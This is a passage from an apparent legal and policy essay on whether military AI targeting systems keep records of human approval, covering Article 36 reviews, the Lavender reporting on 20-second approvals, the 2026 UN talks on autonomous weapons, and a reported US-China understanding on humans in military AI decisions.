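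Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The reviewers could ask whether the weapon records who approved each strike, and make such records a condition of approving the weapon. But the review, like the AI Act's technical documentation, mostly concerns design. It takes place before anyone uses the weapon, so it can't show what an officer did during a particular strike.

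Military policies use the word "traceability", but often in a different sense from Article 12. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes explainability and traceability among its principles of responsible use, and refers to review methods, sources and procedures that make AI understandable. The US Defense Department's 2020 AI principles call for auditable methods, data sources and design documentation. An army could satisfy both by documenting how it built and tested a system. Neither principle specifically requires a record of which officer approved a target or how long she spent on it. National orders may go further, but armies often keep them secret.

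### Twenty seconds per target

A dispute about the Israeli army's use of an AI system called Lavender shows why such details matter. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. Officers often checked only that the target was a man, which they could do by listening to a recording of the person's voice.

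The army denied this account and said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the conditions in international law and in the army's own rules.

Both accounts include a person who looks at each target, but they differ on what that person did. A software log of the officer's ID, the time he opened each file, the recordings he played and his decision might have helped to answer that question.

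| Claim | What the log could settle |
|---|---|
| The army assigned an overseer | Little; orders and duty rosters would be better evidence |
| He was able to change the result | Whether officers in his position had ever rejected a target |
| The system showed him the output | Whether he opened the target's file |
| He responded to it | Whether his account approved the target, and when |
| He examined the material behind it | Which recordings he played, and for how long |
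| He reached an independent judgement | Very little |

The log could show how long the files were open. If nearly all approvals came within 20 seconds, it would be hard to maintain that officers routinely examined the files in full on that screen. The army could reply that other analysts had studied the same people for days beforehand. To test that, an investigator would need those analysts' reports, dated before the approvals. Entries in which the software rated people as likely militants would also be evidence against the description of Lavender as merely a database.

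The log would be least useful for showing what an officer checked. It might show that he played a recording for 12 seconds, but not whether he was listening for what the speaker said about an attack or only for whether the voice was male. If the software wrongly marked 100 people and 95 of them were men, an officer who checked only for a male voice would catch five of the errors, even if he judged every voice correctly.

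Even a complete record of this review would not show whether a strike was lawful. An attack on a real militant is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and a different officer may have made that assessment hours later. An investigator would need a record of that assessment too, including how many civilians the officer expected to be in the building.

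Review times raise the same difficulty here as they did at Cigna, but mistakes have far worse consequences and outsiders are less likely to see the log. Patients can demand Cigna's documents in court, while the family of someone killed in a strike will rarely be able to get an army's targeting records. The AI Act would not help the family if an EU army used such a system.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

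Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of government experts adopted a report with elements for a possible instrument. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticised the report for not reflecting all the progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

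The review conference in November did not start those negotiations. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

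The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

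The drafts cover human control in much more detail than how to prove it. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should ensure that a person assesses the legal obligations, that the weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, and that someone can deactivate it in time. They should also train operators and reduce automation bias as far as possible. The draft has no clause on logs or on recording anyone's judgement. It does require effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents. These would be hard to run without records, though a state could try to rely on interviews.

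The July 2026 draft came closer. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate and function. Even that paragraph would not clearly require a record of human decisions. A weapon could be traceable because it stored every sensor reading that led it to a target, yet not store the name of the commander who decided to launch it.

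The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the paragraph's terms as agreed terms under the law of armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session. He kept the paragraph because it mattered to many other delegations, and added wording to clarify what the concepts required. Türkiye later stated for the record that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards, according to another United Nations transcript. It also rejected any reading that would require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The November mandate leaves the content of the instrument open, so the instrument might not include traceability or a duty to record human decisions.

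Records of human approval could also matter in deciding whether a system is an autonomous weapon. The September report covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A state might present an officer's 20-second approval as an intervention that takes its system outside the definition, much as Uber relied on its risk team to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The best reply is that the definition depends on what the system can do, so a system that could attack without the officer would still be an autonomous weapon even if he approved every strike.

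This wording may also widen the scope of weapons reviews. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that a literal reading could cover sensors and analytical software merely because they can feed into an attack by an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review such software under Article 36, though it isn't clear they intended this. A program that only recommends targets would get more legal scrutiny before its first use, but there would still be no log of who approved its recommendations.

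### The US-China understanding

The United States and China may have agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. On 20 November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

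"Involved" is a weak word without a definition, because it covers both a general who authorises a week of autonomous strikes and an officer who approves each target after 20 seconds. Neither government has said it will keep records of who was involved, or show them to the other. If one accused the other of letting software choose targets alone, they would have no agreed evidence to settle the matter.
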